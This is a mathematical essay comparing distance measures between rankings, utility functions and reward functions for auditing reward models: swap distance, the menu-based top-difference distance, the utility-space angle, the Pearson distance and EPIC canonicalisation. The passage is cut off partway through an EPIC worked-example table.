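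The assumption that *p* is the same for every pair is strong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a correct judgement equal the gap in utility, which is 0.1 between *a* and *b* but 0.9 between *b* and *c*. On a logarithmic scale, an answer that puts *c* above *b* is therefore nine times stronger evidence against these utilities than one that puts *b* above *a*, but the swap distance counts the two equally.

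### Missing comparisons

Labellers often compare only some of the options. Kenneth Bogart extended Kemeny's distance in 1973 to partial orders, which can leave pairs uncompared, but his version did not allow ties. *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings* (Cook, Kress and Seiford, 1986) allows both ties and uncompared pairs, and shows that only one distance satisfies its seven axioms, as was true of Kemeny's axioms. Most of the seven resemble his, but a new one requires an uncompared pair to be as far from a tie as from a strict preference.

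For a single pair, opposite preferences are at distance 2, while a strict preference, a tie and no comparison are each at distance 1 from one another. For longer rankings, each ranking is represented by a table with an entry for every ordered pair (*i*, *j*), which is 1 if the ranking prefers *i* to *j*, 1/2 if it ties them and 0 otherwise. The distance between two rankings is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in their tables.

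It may be wrong to treat a missing comparison as a kind of judgement. Romano and colleagues describe three ways to handle options that a person did not rank. We can count only the pairs in which the person ranked both options, which makes sense for someone who ranks only the films they have watched. We can tie all the unranked options at the bottom. Or we can assume that ranked options beat unranked ones, but skip pairs in which the person ranked neither.

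The choice matters for a common kind of label, in which a labeller picks only the best of several answers. Suppose the labeller picks *a* and doesn't say which of *b* and *c* is better. The table shows the label's distance from the user's true ranking and from the two reward models in the running example. A reversed pair counts as 2, and a pair tied in only one of the two rankings being compared counts as 1.

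| Treatment of *b* and *c* | True ranking (*abc*) | Model 1 (*bac*) | Model 2 (*acb*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all pairs involving an unranked answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie them below *a* | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Put both below *a*, skip the pair *b*, *c* | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first treatment discards the whole label. Tying *b* and *c* makes the true ranking look slightly wrong, because that ranking orders two answers the labeller never compared. Romano and colleagues object that such a tie comes from the coding and is not a judgement. The last treatment fits this label best, because it uses exactly the information the labeller gave.

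Skipping pairs can violate the triangle inequality, however. A label with no comparisons would be at distance zero from both *abc* and *cba*, although those two are as far apart as possible. So we can no longer bound other distances by using a partial label as a stand-in for the truth. When some people rank more options than others, we also have to decide how much influence each person should have. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (2018) describes a normalised version of the distance that gives each person equal influence.

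### Two swaps with different costs

In the running example, Model 1 (*bac*) and Model 2 (*acb*) are each one swap from the true ranking *abc* and two swaps from each other, so the true ranking is halfway between them.

But the swap in Model 2 can do more harm. A system that picks whichever of two answers its reward model scores higher can lose at most 0.1 under Model 1 and 0.9 under Model 2.

Giving more weight to swaps at the top would put Model 1 further from the true ranking than Model 2, although Model 1's mistake loses less utility. Giving more weight to swaps at the bottom would work here, but only because of these particular utilities. If the true utilities were 1, 0.1 and 0, the ranking would still be *abc*, but Model 1 could lose 0.9 and Model 2 only 0.1. Any distance that we compute from the rankings alone is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which model is more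 dangerous.

The problem is worse in longer lists. Suppose there are ten answers, nine with utilities between 0.99 and 1 and one with utility 0. A model that reverses the first nine is 36 swaps from the true ranking but can lose at most 0.01. A model that only swaps the last two is one swap away and can lose 0.99 or more. More generally, swapping any two neighbours can lose almost the whole range of utility if the higher one and everything above it are worth about 1, and the lower one and everything below it are worth about 0. A small positive distance between rankings therefore does not guarantee low regret.

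When outcomes are uncertain, a system can choose badly even if the distance between its model's ranking and the true ranking is zero. Suppose the true utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.9 and 0, and a model gives *b* a utility of 0.1 instead, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A system using the model would reject *b* for a gamble with an 11% chance of *a* and an 89% chance of *c*, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.11. It would lose 0.79, since *b* is really worth 0.9. An agent in a sequential task faces choices like this whenever its actions have uncertain results.

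For choices without uncertainty, we could fix the distance by weighting each pair by its true gap in utility, though this gives up neutrality. Model 1 would then be at distance 0.1 and Model 2 at 0.9. This distance satisfies betweenness. It also bounds the loss, because whenever the system picks a worse answer over a better one, the sum includes the gap between them. But we can't compute it from the rankings, since the weights depend on the utilities.

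### When only the order is available

Defenders of ranking distances can reply that we may know only the order. Cook and colleagues developed their distance for cases in which voters can say what they prefer but not by how much. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) say in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation* that rankings are easy to collect and do not depend on a scale. According to the blog post *rankings versus ratings* (2015), which reports on a decision theory conference, getting ratings from people is much harder than getting preferences, and the ratings are often unreliable.

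Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is harder still. Suppose one user prefers *a* to *b* by 0.1 and another prefers *b* to *a* by 0.9. Adding up their utilities favours *b*. But if we multiply all of the first user's utilities by 10, they still describe the same preferences, even over lotteries, and the sum now favours *a*. We can't tell from the two users' preferences which sum is right. Counting disagreements avoids this problem because a reversed pair counts the same for everybody, but it assumes that a weak preference should have as much weight as a strong one.

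The reply is convincing when the task is to summarise many people's views, or to describe how two models differ without predicting any harm. It is weaker for a single user, whose choices between lotteries can reveal the gaps in utility. It also doesn't make it possible to bound regret. If a designer knows only the order, it is useful to know which pairs a model gets right, but not how many. A system choosing between outcomes that are certain loses nothing if its model correctly orders every pair it will face, whatever the utilities are.

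## Counting disagreements in what would be chosen

The swap distance compares two rankings pair by pair, but people often choose from more than two options. Suppose someone ranks five options and always picks the best one available. Swapping the top two gives a ranking at swap distance 1 from the original, and so does swapping the bottom two. But swapping the top two changes the choice in every menu (set of available options) that contains both. There are 2³ = 8 such menus, since each of the other three options may or may not be included. Swapping the bottom two changes the choice in only one menu, the one containing just those two.

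Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok use this example in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* to argue for a distance based on choices. They also give a case from the 2020 US presidential election. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about two minor candidates cast the same vote, while two people who disagree only about Trump and Biden, their top two candidates, cast opposite votes. Yet the swap distance is 1 for both pairs.

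### The top-difference distance

For every menu, Nishimura and Ok find the best options under each of the two preferences and count the options that are best under only one of them. The distance is the total over all menus:

*D*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ |*M*(*S*, *X*) △ *M*(*S*, *Y*)|.

Here *S* is a menu, *M*(*S*, *X*) is the set of options in *S* that *X* ranks below no other option in *S*, and △ gives the options in exactly one of the two sets. A strict ranking has one best option in each menu, so a menu adds 2 if two strict rankings have different best options and 0 if they have the same one.

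Three answers give four menus with a real choice:

| Menu | True ranking (*abc*) | Model 1 (*bac*) | Model 2 (*acb*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| *a*, *c* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *b*, *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | *b* | *a* |

Model 1 differs from the true ranking in two menus, so its distance is 4. Model 2 differs in one, so its distance is 2. The largest possible distance is 8, between *abc* and *cba*, and dividing by it gives the share of menus in which the choice differs. That share is a half for Model 1 and a quarter for Model 2, although both models are the same swap distance from the true ranking.

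Listing the menus soon becomes impractical, since 10 options have 1,013 of them and 30 options have more than a billion. For strict rankings of *n* options, Nishimura and Ok derive a shortcut:

*D*(*X*, *Y*) = 2(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^(*c*ₓ + 1),

where the sum runs over the options *x*, and *c*ₓ is the number of options that both rankings put below *x*. For Model 1, this number is 1 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*, so the distance is 14 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 4.

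The definition also covers people who cannot compare some options. For example, a strict ranking of four options can be changed by reversing the bottom three or by deleting every comparison. Bogart's extension of Kemeny's distance gives 6 for both changes. The top-difference distance gives 8 for the reversal and 17 for the deletion, because someone who can't compare anything might pick any option from any menu.

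Nishimura and Ok call *D* a semimetric, their word for a pseudometric. It is a metric on total rankings, with or without ties, and on partial orders without ties. It is only a pseudometric when some preferences have ties where others have missing comparisons, because in both cases either option could be chosen. Someone who is indifferent between all options is therefore at distance zero from someone who can't compare any of them. For the same reason, a label that picks *a* and leaves *b* and *c* uncompared is at distance 1 from the true ranking, the same as a label that picks *a* and ties *b* and *c*.

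### Which of Kemeny's axioms it gives up

The top-difference distance keeps Kemeny's neutrality but weakens betweenness, as any distance that weights swaps by position must. With three answers, swapping the top two adds 4 to a route's length and swapping the bottom two adds 2, so the two routes from *abc* to *cba* have lengths 10 and 8. The distance between the two rankings is 8. The longer route, through *bac* and *bca*, counts the full menu twice because the choice from it changes first from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, prove that between any two rankings there is a route that changes the choice from each menu at most once, and they require distances to add up only along such routes.

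Nishimura and Ok use a similar idea for preferences with ties and gaps. They prove that *D* is the only pseudometric that satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Additivity | Distances add up along a route that adds or removes one strict comparison at a time to match the target. A step may remove "*a* above *b*" only if everything the target puts above *b* is already above it. |
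| Equal units | If *a* and *b* are below everything else and not yet compared, putting *a* above *b* costs 1, whichever options they are. |
| Menu counting | Adding or removing "*a* above *b*" costs this unit times the number of menus in which it changes whether *b* is a best option. |
| Strict part only | Two preferences with the same strict comparisons are at distance zero. |

Reducibility fails as well. Adding a new answer in last place to both rankings doubles the distance, because every menu on which they disagree now occurs both with and without that answer. Adding one in first place leaves the distance unchanged, because both rankings agree on every menu that includes the new answer. When lists differ in length, comparing the share of menus on which rankings disagree is therefore safer than comparing raw distances.

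Weakening betweenness also breaks the link with majority rule. Baldiga and Green give an example in which 49% of people have the ranking *abc*, 48% have *cba* and 3% have *bca*. Majorities prefer *b* to *c*, *c* to *a* and *b* to *a*, so Kemeny's method selects *bca*, though only 3% of people put *b* first. If all four menus are equally likely, the choice under *bca* matches a randomly selected person's choice 39% of the time, compared with 50% for *abc*. Which ranking represents the group better depends on how often the group will have all three options.

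### Weights for positions, menus and options

Farnoud and colleagues start from the axioms rather than from menus. They prove that if we keep neutrality, only require distances to add up along one route, and allow different rankings to be at distance zero, the possible distances are exactly the weighted Kendall distances. A weighted Kendall distance gives each pair of neighbouring positions a weight, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of neighbour swaps that turns one into the other.

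The distance between two rankings must be the smallest total over all routes between them. If we set the distance from *abc* to *cba* at 10, the total for the longer route, it would exceed the sum of the steps along the shorter one, which violates the triangle inequality. *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) uses two conditions to characterise a class of position-weighted distances, and finds that the distance given by the shortest route is the only metric in the class that generalises Kemeny's. If the weights never increase down the list, *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* gives a direct formula, so there is no need to search through routes.

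Farnoud and colleagues were thinking partly of search engines, where the first result gets far more clicks than the second, and the differences further down are much smaller. For their list of cities, they suggest weights that fall by 10% with each position. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top then adds 1 to the distance, and swapping Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth place adds 0.9³, or about 0.73. On strict rankings, the top-difference distance is the weighted Kendall distance with weights that fall faster, halving with each position, so the Melbourne swap counts eight times as much as the Toronto swap.

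Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, combine the two approaches for strict rankings. Their distance is

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ β(|*S*|) × μ(*M*(*S*, *X*) △ *M*(*S*, *Y*)),

where β(|*S*|) is a weight that depends on the size of the menu, and μ adds up the importance of the options on which the choices differ. A search company might give more importance to sponsored links, for example. The distance is neutral only if all options are equally important. With equal importance, counting only menus of two gives the swap distance, up to a change of unit, and counting all menus equally gives the top-difference distance.

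The axioms are Farnoud and colleagues' weaker betweenness and two conditions on the distance between rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours. Together they make this distance equal to a factor for the position times the sum of the two options' importance. For three answers, the factor is β(2) + β(3) at the top and β(2) at the bottom. If the weights β for menu sizes are not negative, a swap at the top therefore has at least as large a factor as one further down, and Aveni and colleagues show that this holds for lists of any length. If all answers are equally important, no choice of these weights can put Model 2 further from the truth than Model 1, and the two tie when only pairs count.

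### Position and stakes

Counting disagreements ranks the two models wrongly if we care about losses. Averaged over the four menus, Model 1 loses 0.05 (0.1 in each of two menus) and Model 2 loses 0.225 (0.9 in one). Model 1 is twice as far from the truth by the count, but its average loss is less than a quarter of Model 2's.

Weighting by position is a good substitute for weighting by stakes when the largest gaps in value are near the top, as they are for clicks on search results. In the running example, the large gap is at the bottom. The same is true for a developer who mainly worries that a model will give a terrible answer when a mediocre one was available. In such cases, top-heavy weights will understate the errors that matter most.

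With only three answers, we can fix this by choosing importance weights that match the utilities. If *a* has importance 0.1, *b* 0 and *c* 0.9, the importances of any two answers add up to the gap in utility between them. If we count all menus equally, Model 1 is then at distance 0.2 and Model 2 at distance 0.9, which are their total losses over the four menus.

This generally fails with four answers. Suppose the utilities of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The importance of *a* and *b* would have to add up to 0.3, and so would that of *c* and *d*, for a total of 0.6. But *a* and *c* would have to add up to 0.7, and so would *b* and *d*, for a total of 1.4. Both totals are the combined importance of all four answers, so no such weights exist.

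### Choosing the menu weights

Baldiga and Green define the distance between two preferences as the probability that they lead to different choices from a random menu. Each menu is weighted by how often it occurs, so choosing the weights is an empirical question.

*The Unavailable Candidate Model* (Lu and Boutilier, 2010) describes a hiring committee that ranks candidates, some of whom may take other jobs before they get an offer. Each candidate is unavailable with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the choice only if both are available and no one above them is, so each step down the list multiplies the weight of a swap by *p*. If *p* is 0, only the top candidate matters. As *p* approaches 1, almost every choice the committee faces is between just two candidates, and the relative weights approach those of the swap distance.

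We can use this model to check whether a set of weights is plausible. The top-difference distance corresponds to *p* = 0.5, as if a coin toss decided whether each option was available. The weights for the list of cities correspond to *p* = 0.9, as if a person could usually live in only one of the ten.

Best-of-*n* sampling is a natural source of menus for language models. A developer draws *n* answers from the model, scores them with a reward model and outputs the one with the highest score. These papers don't propose treating the sampled answers as a menu, but I infer that they can be treated this way because they fit Baldiga and Green's definition directly. Suppose a language model gives *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, as the reference model did earlier. Model 1 picks the wrong answer whenever the sample contains both *a* and *b*, and Model 2 does so whenever the sample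 contains *b* and *c* but not *a*.

| Answers sampled | Model 1 picks wrongly | Model 2 picks wrongly | Average loss, Model 1 | Average loss, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 36% | 0.006 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 23% | 52% | 0.023 | 0.467 |
| 8 | 53% | 41% | 0.053 | 0.372 |
| 16 | 81% | 19% | 0.081 | 0.167 |

With two or four samples, Model 2 is further from the truth because *a* is rare, which makes the menu of *b* and *c* much more common than the menu of *a* and *b*. No weights based on menu size alone could produce this result. With eight samples, Model 1 is further away, because *a* now appears more often than not. The models' average losses don't change order until *n* reaches 22, so a distance that uses the right menu frequencies can still rank the models differently from the losses.

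A bad choice of weights can put models that behave differently at distance zero. If an auditor assumes that all three answers are always available, Model 2 is at distance zero from the truth, even though it makes an error when *a* is missing. The opposite mistake is to count only pairs when most menus are large. Lu and Boutilier give an example in which almost half of the voters rank *a* first, the rest split between *c* and *d*, and everyone ranks *b* second. Kemeny's method ranks *b* first, so when all the candidates are available, the committee picks someone who is nobody's first choice. That leaves almost twice as many voters dissatisfied as picking *a* would.

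An auditor with records of real menus can compare the predicted rate of disagreement with the actual one. Without records, the auditor can recompute the distances under several plausible sets of weights and see whether the order of the models changes. If one model errs on every menu where the other errs, and on others too, no set of weights can make it closer. Models 1 and 2 never err on the same menu, so their order depends on the weights.

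## Including strength of preference

The number of disagreements, over pairs or over menus, is the same whether *b* is nearly as good as *a* or nearly as bad as *c*. But specifications can differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose between pairs of outcomes while working on different tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. Changing the task left the broad order of the categories of outcome intact, though rankings within some categories changed. But exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

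We can include strength of preference by comparing preferences over lotteries, which determine a utility function up to a positive affine transformation. Two utility functions should then be at distance zero exactly when they rank all lotteries the same way.

### Choosing a scale

The utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (30, 28, 10) express the same preferences over lotteries, so we have to put two lists of utilities on a common scale before we subtract one from the other. One common scale, used in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), gives the worst option 0 and the best 1. We subtract the lowest utility from every utility and divide by the range. Another scale has mean zero and unit length. We subtract the mean from every utility and divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares.

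The choice of scale can change which of two models is closer to the true utilities. Suppose Model 3 scores *a*, *b* and *c* as 1, 0.75 and 0, which is the right order but undervalues *b*. On the 0-to-1 scale, its Euclidean distance from the true utilities is 0.15, while Model 1, which swaps *a* and *b*, is slightly closer at 0.14. Rescaling all the utilities to mean zero and unit length leaves Model 3 at 0.15 but moves Model 1 to 0.18, so Model 3 is now closer.

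Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, call distances of this kind "rather ad-hoc", because there seems to be no rule for picking the scale. The choice of scale also affects guarantees of accuracy. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, asked people to compare possible results of a heart transplant system and inferred how much weight they gave to goals such as survival and fairness. Their method needs weights that add up to 1 in one part and weights of unit length in another. An error of at most ε on one scale guarantees only an error of at most ε√*d* on the other, where *d* is the number of goals, so with four goals the bound doubles.

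Sometimes one scale is natural. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) study the utility of money over a fixed range. They set the utility of the lowest amount to 0 and the highest to 1, since everybody ranks these last and first. One of their distances is the largest gap between two utility functions, which is easy to interpret on this scale. It is 0.15 between the true utilities and Model 3, because the user would swap *b* for a gamble between *a* and *c* only if the chance of *a* were above 90%, while under Model 3 anything above 75% would be enough. This argument for the 0-to-1 scale doesn't apply to answers to a question, which have no agreed best and worst.

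Both scales discard the overall size of the utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) does this so that it can estimate how strongly a language model's choices respond to expected utility. Doubling all the utilities while halving this sensitivity would predict the same choices, so the paper fixes the utilities at 0 and 1, which leaves one sensitivity to estimate.

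### Two conditions and an angle

Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, chose a distance by stating conditions it should satisfy, as Kemeny did for rankings. They had voters and candidates in mind, but their argument applies to any options that we have no prior reason to treat differently from one another.

Their first condition concerns compromises. Suppose Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences. If both of them prefer lottery *L* to lottery *M* at the start, it would be odd for Alice to prefer *M* somewhere along the way. Durand and colleagues prove that the utilities that keep everything Alice and Betty agree on are the weighted sums

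*p* × (Alice's utilities) + *q* × (Betty's utilities) + a constant,

where *p* and *q* are not negative. As the weight moves from Alice to Betty, these sums trace out a path, and the condition is that no other path between the two is shorter. It doesn't apply to exact opposites, who agree only about ties. The second condition is that relabelling the options leaves distances unchanged.

These resemble Kemeny's betweenness and neutrality, but betweenness is less restrictive here. Two rankings can have several paths of compromises between them, and Kemeny's result depends on all of those paths having the same length. Two utility functions have only one such path, so betweenness can't require different paths to have equal lengths. Durand and colleagues make up for this by considering only Riemannian metrics. In a Riemannian metric, the distance between two points is the length of the shortest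 path, and Pythagoras' theorem holds over very short steps, as it does on any smooth surface.

With at least four options, only one Riemannian metric then meets both conditions, apart from a change of unit. It is the angle between the two lists of utilities after we subtract the mean from each:

θ = arccos[ *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) ],

where *u* and *v* are the centred lists, *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of their entries, and |*u*| is the length of *u*.

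We can see why by scaling every utility function to have mean zero and unit length. For four options, the scaled functions form an ordinary sphere, and the paths of compromises are arcs of great circles, like long-haul flight routes. Eugenio Beltrami proved in the nineteenth century that if these arcs are the shortest paths, the surface has the same curvature everywhere. It must therefore be a round sphere, though perhaps only after we stretch the space in some direction. Relabelling rules out stretching, because a stretched sphere would give some options more influence than others.

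In the running example, Model 1 is at an angle of 10.4° from the true utilities and Model 2 is at 109.6°. These angles add up to 120°, the angle between the two models, so the true utilities are on the path between them. Therefore, whenever both models prefer one lottery to another, the user does too. Under the swap distance, the truth is also between the models, but exactly halfway.

### Why three options are not enough

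With three options, the sphere is a circle. A circle has only one route in each direction between two points, so the condition on shortest paths rules out very little.

Durand and colleagues give a counterexample based on the 0-to-1 scale. One option has utility 1, one has 0, and the third is in between. Changing the middle utility moves the point along an edge of a cube, and six such edges form a closed loop of length 6. Distance along this loop satisfies both conditions but isn't proportional to the angle. To get from the true utilities to Model 1, we raise *b* from 0.9 to 1 and then lower *a* from 1 to 0.9, a distance of 0.2. To get to Model 2, we lower *b* from 0.9 to 0 and then raise *c* from 0 to 0.9, a distance of 1.8. Model 2 is therefore 9 times as far from the true utilities as Model 1 along the loop, and 10.5 times as far by angle. So the angle is a reasonable choice for three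 answers, but the theorem doesn't require it.

### The chance of disagreeing about two lotteries

Ha and Haddawy use a distance that doesn't change when someone's utilities are rescaled, so they don't have to choose a scale. It is the probability that two people rank two random lotteries differently, where every possible lottery is equally likely. Ha and Haddawy wanted a recommendation system to use this distance to find the earlier user most similar to a new user, then fill in the new user's unknown preferences from that person's.

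The probability of disagreement is closely related to the angle. Swapping one lottery for another changes the probability of each option, and we can think of the list of changes as an arrow. Someone likes the swap if the angle between the arrow and their centred utilities is less than 90°. Two people whose centred utilities are at an angle θ disagree when the arrow falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. If all directions were equally likely, the chance of disagreement would be 2θ/360°, or θ/180°. This gives 5.8% for Model 1 and 60.9% for Model 2.

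The directions are not quite equally likely, because the set of all lotteries has corners. With three options, the set is a triangle, and the arrows between its points are spread evenly along the sides of a regular hexagon instead of around a circle. The chance of disagreement is then the distance along Durand's loop divided by 3, the largest distance possible on it. This chance is 0.2/3 = 1/15 for Model 1 and 1.8/3 = 3/5 for Model 2.

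Ha and Haddawy's first example compares the utilities (0, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 4). On the 0-to-1 scale these become (0, 1/2, 1) and (0, 2/3, 1), which are 1/6 apart on the loop, so the probability should be 1/18. The paper gives 1/9, apparently by mistake. Its answer of 1/3 for the second example, (0, 1, 2) against (0, 2, 1), is correct.

Ha and Haddawy's distance meets both of Durand's conditions for any number of options, yet it isn't proportional to the angle. The theorem excludes it only by requiring a Riemannian metric. When Alice and Betty rank a pair of lotteries differently, a compromise between them agrees with exactly one of them, except in the rare case of a tie, so the probabilities of disagreement add up along the path. Relabelling the options doesn't change the distance. The Riemannian requirement is about geometry and has no obvious meaning for preferences, so anyone who prefers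 a probability to an angle can reject that requirement and keep both conditions.

In practice, the chance of disagreement is often close to θ/180°, because the central limit theorem applies when there are many options and none has a utility far more extreme than the rest. Ha and Haddawy suggest averaging only over lotteries that can actually occur, which may change the result much more than the choice between a circle and a hexagon.

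### From correlation to distance

Statisticians usually measure the similarity of two lists with the Pearson correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) points out that ρ is the cosine of the angle between the lists after we subtract the mean from each. The angle in Durand's theorem is therefore arccos ρ.

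Gleave and colleagues use ρ in a different formula, the Pearson distance, which is the last step of their EPIC distance between reward functions:

*D* = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

Let *x* and *y* be the two lists on the scale with mean zero and unit length. The squared distance between them is

|*x* − *y*|² = |*x*|² + |*y*|² − 2 *x* · *y* = 2 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2).

Since ρ = cos θ, it follows that

*D* = |*x* − *y*|/2 = sin(θ/2).

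If we picture two sets of preferences as cities on a globe of radius 1, the angle is the distance between them along the surface, and the Pearson distance is half the length of a straight tunnel between them. Both measures rank pairs from closest to furthest in the same order. The Pearson distance is 0 for equivalent preferences and 1 for exact opposites. It is 0.09 for Model 1 and 0.82 for Model 2.

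Only the angle is additive along a path of compromises. The true utilities are on the path between Models 1 and 2, but their Pearson distances to the two models sum to 0.91, while the models are 0.87 apart. This matters little for sorting models by closeness, but a Pearson distance of 0.8 doesn't mean twice as much disagreement as a distance of 0.4.

The formula needs the square root because 1 − ρ alone violates the triangle inequality. In the running example, 1 − ρ is 0.016 between Model 1 and the truth and 1.335 between the truth and Model 2. These add up to 1.351, but 1 − ρ between the two models is 1.5. Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, notes that many researchers nevertheless use 1 − ρ to group genes or brain scans into clusters. Solo worries that without the triangle inequality, two items can both be close to a third and still be far from each other, so a cluster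 may contain items that are not similar. The same would apply to clusters of learned rewards.

Two similar formulas can badly mislead an auditor. One is √(1 − ρ²), which van Dongen and Enright describe for cases where a strong negative correlation should count as a close relationship. It would assign a distance of zero to a reward model that reverses every true preference. The other is the cosine without centring. If we add 5 to every true utility and every Model 2 score, the cosine between the lists is 0.99, but the correlation is still −0.34.

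*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) uses cosine similarity to compare the utilities of 23 language models. It fitted the utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. The strength of a preference here comes from how consistently a model chose one outcome over another. Strength measured this way may not predict choices between lotteries, so the paper also compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller for more capable models. For weaker models, cosine similarity is therefore less informative about how they would choose under uncertainty.

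### Indifference and welfare

Someone who is indifferent between all the options can't be placed on the sphere. Subtracting the mean makes all their utilities zero, so the list has no direction and its angle to any other list is undefined. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 fails too, because it would mean dividing by a range of zero.

We can't solve this by adding a point for indifference and choosing sensible distances to it. The utilities (0.001, 0.0009, 0) express the same preferences as (1, 0.9, 0), and we can shrink them further to get as close to (0, 0, 0) as we like. If the distance changed smoothly with the utilities, the user would be at distance zero from total indifference, and so would everyone else, including someone with exactly opposite preferences. By the triangle inequality, all distances would then be zero. Durand and colleagues therefore leave indifference out,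 and Gleave and colleagues' proof that the Pearson distance is a pseudometric applies only to scores that are not all equal.

Ha and Haddawy's distance does include indifference, but it jumps suddenly when a person becomes indifferent. It counts a tie as a disagreement with any strict preference, so an indifferent person is at distance 1 from everyone else, as far away as an exact opposite. Counting a tie as half a disagreement, as Kemeny did, would make the distance 1/2, which seems more sensible.

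For an auditor, this problem arises with reward models whose scores barely differ. Scores of 0.501, 0.5009 and 0.5 are at distance zero from the true utilities. Rounded to two decimal places, the scores are all equal, so their distance from any other set of scores is undefined. An error of 0.001 in a single score could also change their order and relative spacing almost arbitrarily. Before computing a correlation, it helps to check that the spread of the scores is well above the noise.

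People's preferences alone don't determine how one person's gains and losses compare with another's, and putting everyone on the same sphere doesn't change that. Durand and colleagues give the example of two voters whose utilities for three candidates, with mean zero and unit length, are (0, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79). The second voter's lower figure for the third candidate doesn't show that she dislikes that candidate more, since both voters give the candidate 0 on the 0-to-1 scale. We gave both lists the same length only to measure the angle between them.

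### Strength and stakes

The table compares the three models. For each model, the last column gives the most the user could lose if a system used it to choose between two lotteries.

| Model | Scores | Swaps from truth | Angle | Pearson distance | Chance of disagreement | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 1, 0 | 1 | 10.4° | 0.09 | 1/15 | 0.19 |
| Model 2 | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1 | 109.6° | 0.82 | 3/5 | 0.99 |
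| Model 3 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 0 | 8.7° | 0.08 | 1/20 | 0.15 |

Model 1's choices can lose the user more when the options include lotteries. When it chooses between two certain answers, the user loses at most 0.1. But Model 1 scores *a* at 0.9, the same as a gamble with a 90% chance of *b* and a 10% chance of *c*, so it would choose a very slightly better gamble over *a*. The user values *a* at 1 and the gamble at about 0.81, so the user would lose about 0.19.

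Here the angle, the Pearson distance and the chance of disagreement all order the models by their largest losses, but the swap distance doesn't. The improvement is greater in the earlier example of nine good answers and a terrible one, where reversing the good answers takes 36 swaps and swapping the last two answers takes one. If the good answers have utilities evenly spaced from 1 down to 0.99, the angle is 1.2° for the reversal and 96° for the single swap.

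But the angle also depends on options that everyone agrees on. If we add a disastrous answer *d* to the original three, and the user and both models give it −10, Model 2's angle falls from 109.6° to 7.9° and Model 1's from 10.4° to 0.9°. The swap distance doesn't change, since every ranking puts *d* last.

The smaller angle is right if a system could give answer *d*, because avoiding *d* then matters far more than the order of the other three, and the measure should reflect that Model 2 gets this right. If no system would ever give that answer, including it makes a model that prefers a useless answer to a good one look nearly perfect. An auditor who collects test answers should be careful with extreme examples, since a handful of terrible answers can produce a high correlation between two reward models that disagree about everything else.

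## Comparing reward functions when the environment is unknown

The Pearson distance compares two lists of scores. In a task with many steps, potential shaping can change these scores greatly without changing which policies are better, so we have to remove the shaping before comparing them. Gleave and colleagues do this in their EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so a developer can compute it without knowing which environment the agent will end up in.

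### The procedure

Computing EPIC takes three steps:

1. Choose a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets in the comparison.
2. Canonicalise both reward functions. This replaces each one with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping.
3. Draw transitions from the coverage distribution and take the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards on them.

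The canonical version of a reward *R* is

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γE[*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′)] − E[*R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′)] − γE[*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)].

The lower-case letters stand for one particular transition. *S* and *S*′ are independent random states from the state distribution, *A* is a random action from the action distribution, and E is the average over them.

If *m*(*s*) denotes E[*R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′)], the average reward for leaving state *s*, then the second and third terms are γ*m*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*), which is potential shaping with *m* as the potential. Any earlier shaping of *R* with a potential Φ lowered the reward of every transition out of *s* by Φ(*s*). This also lowered *m*(*s*) by Φ(*s*), so subtracting *m*(*s*) cancels the change. Likewise, the γΦ(*s*′) that shaping added cancels against a −γΦ(*s*′) inside γ*m*(*s*′). The last term is a constant that cancels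 what remains.

For example, a world might have two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and uniform distributions. *R* gives a reward of 1 for arriving in state 2 and 0 for arriving in state 1. *R*′ adds shaping to *R*, with a potential of 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2.

| Transition | *R* | *R*′ | Canonical *R* | Canonical *R*′ |
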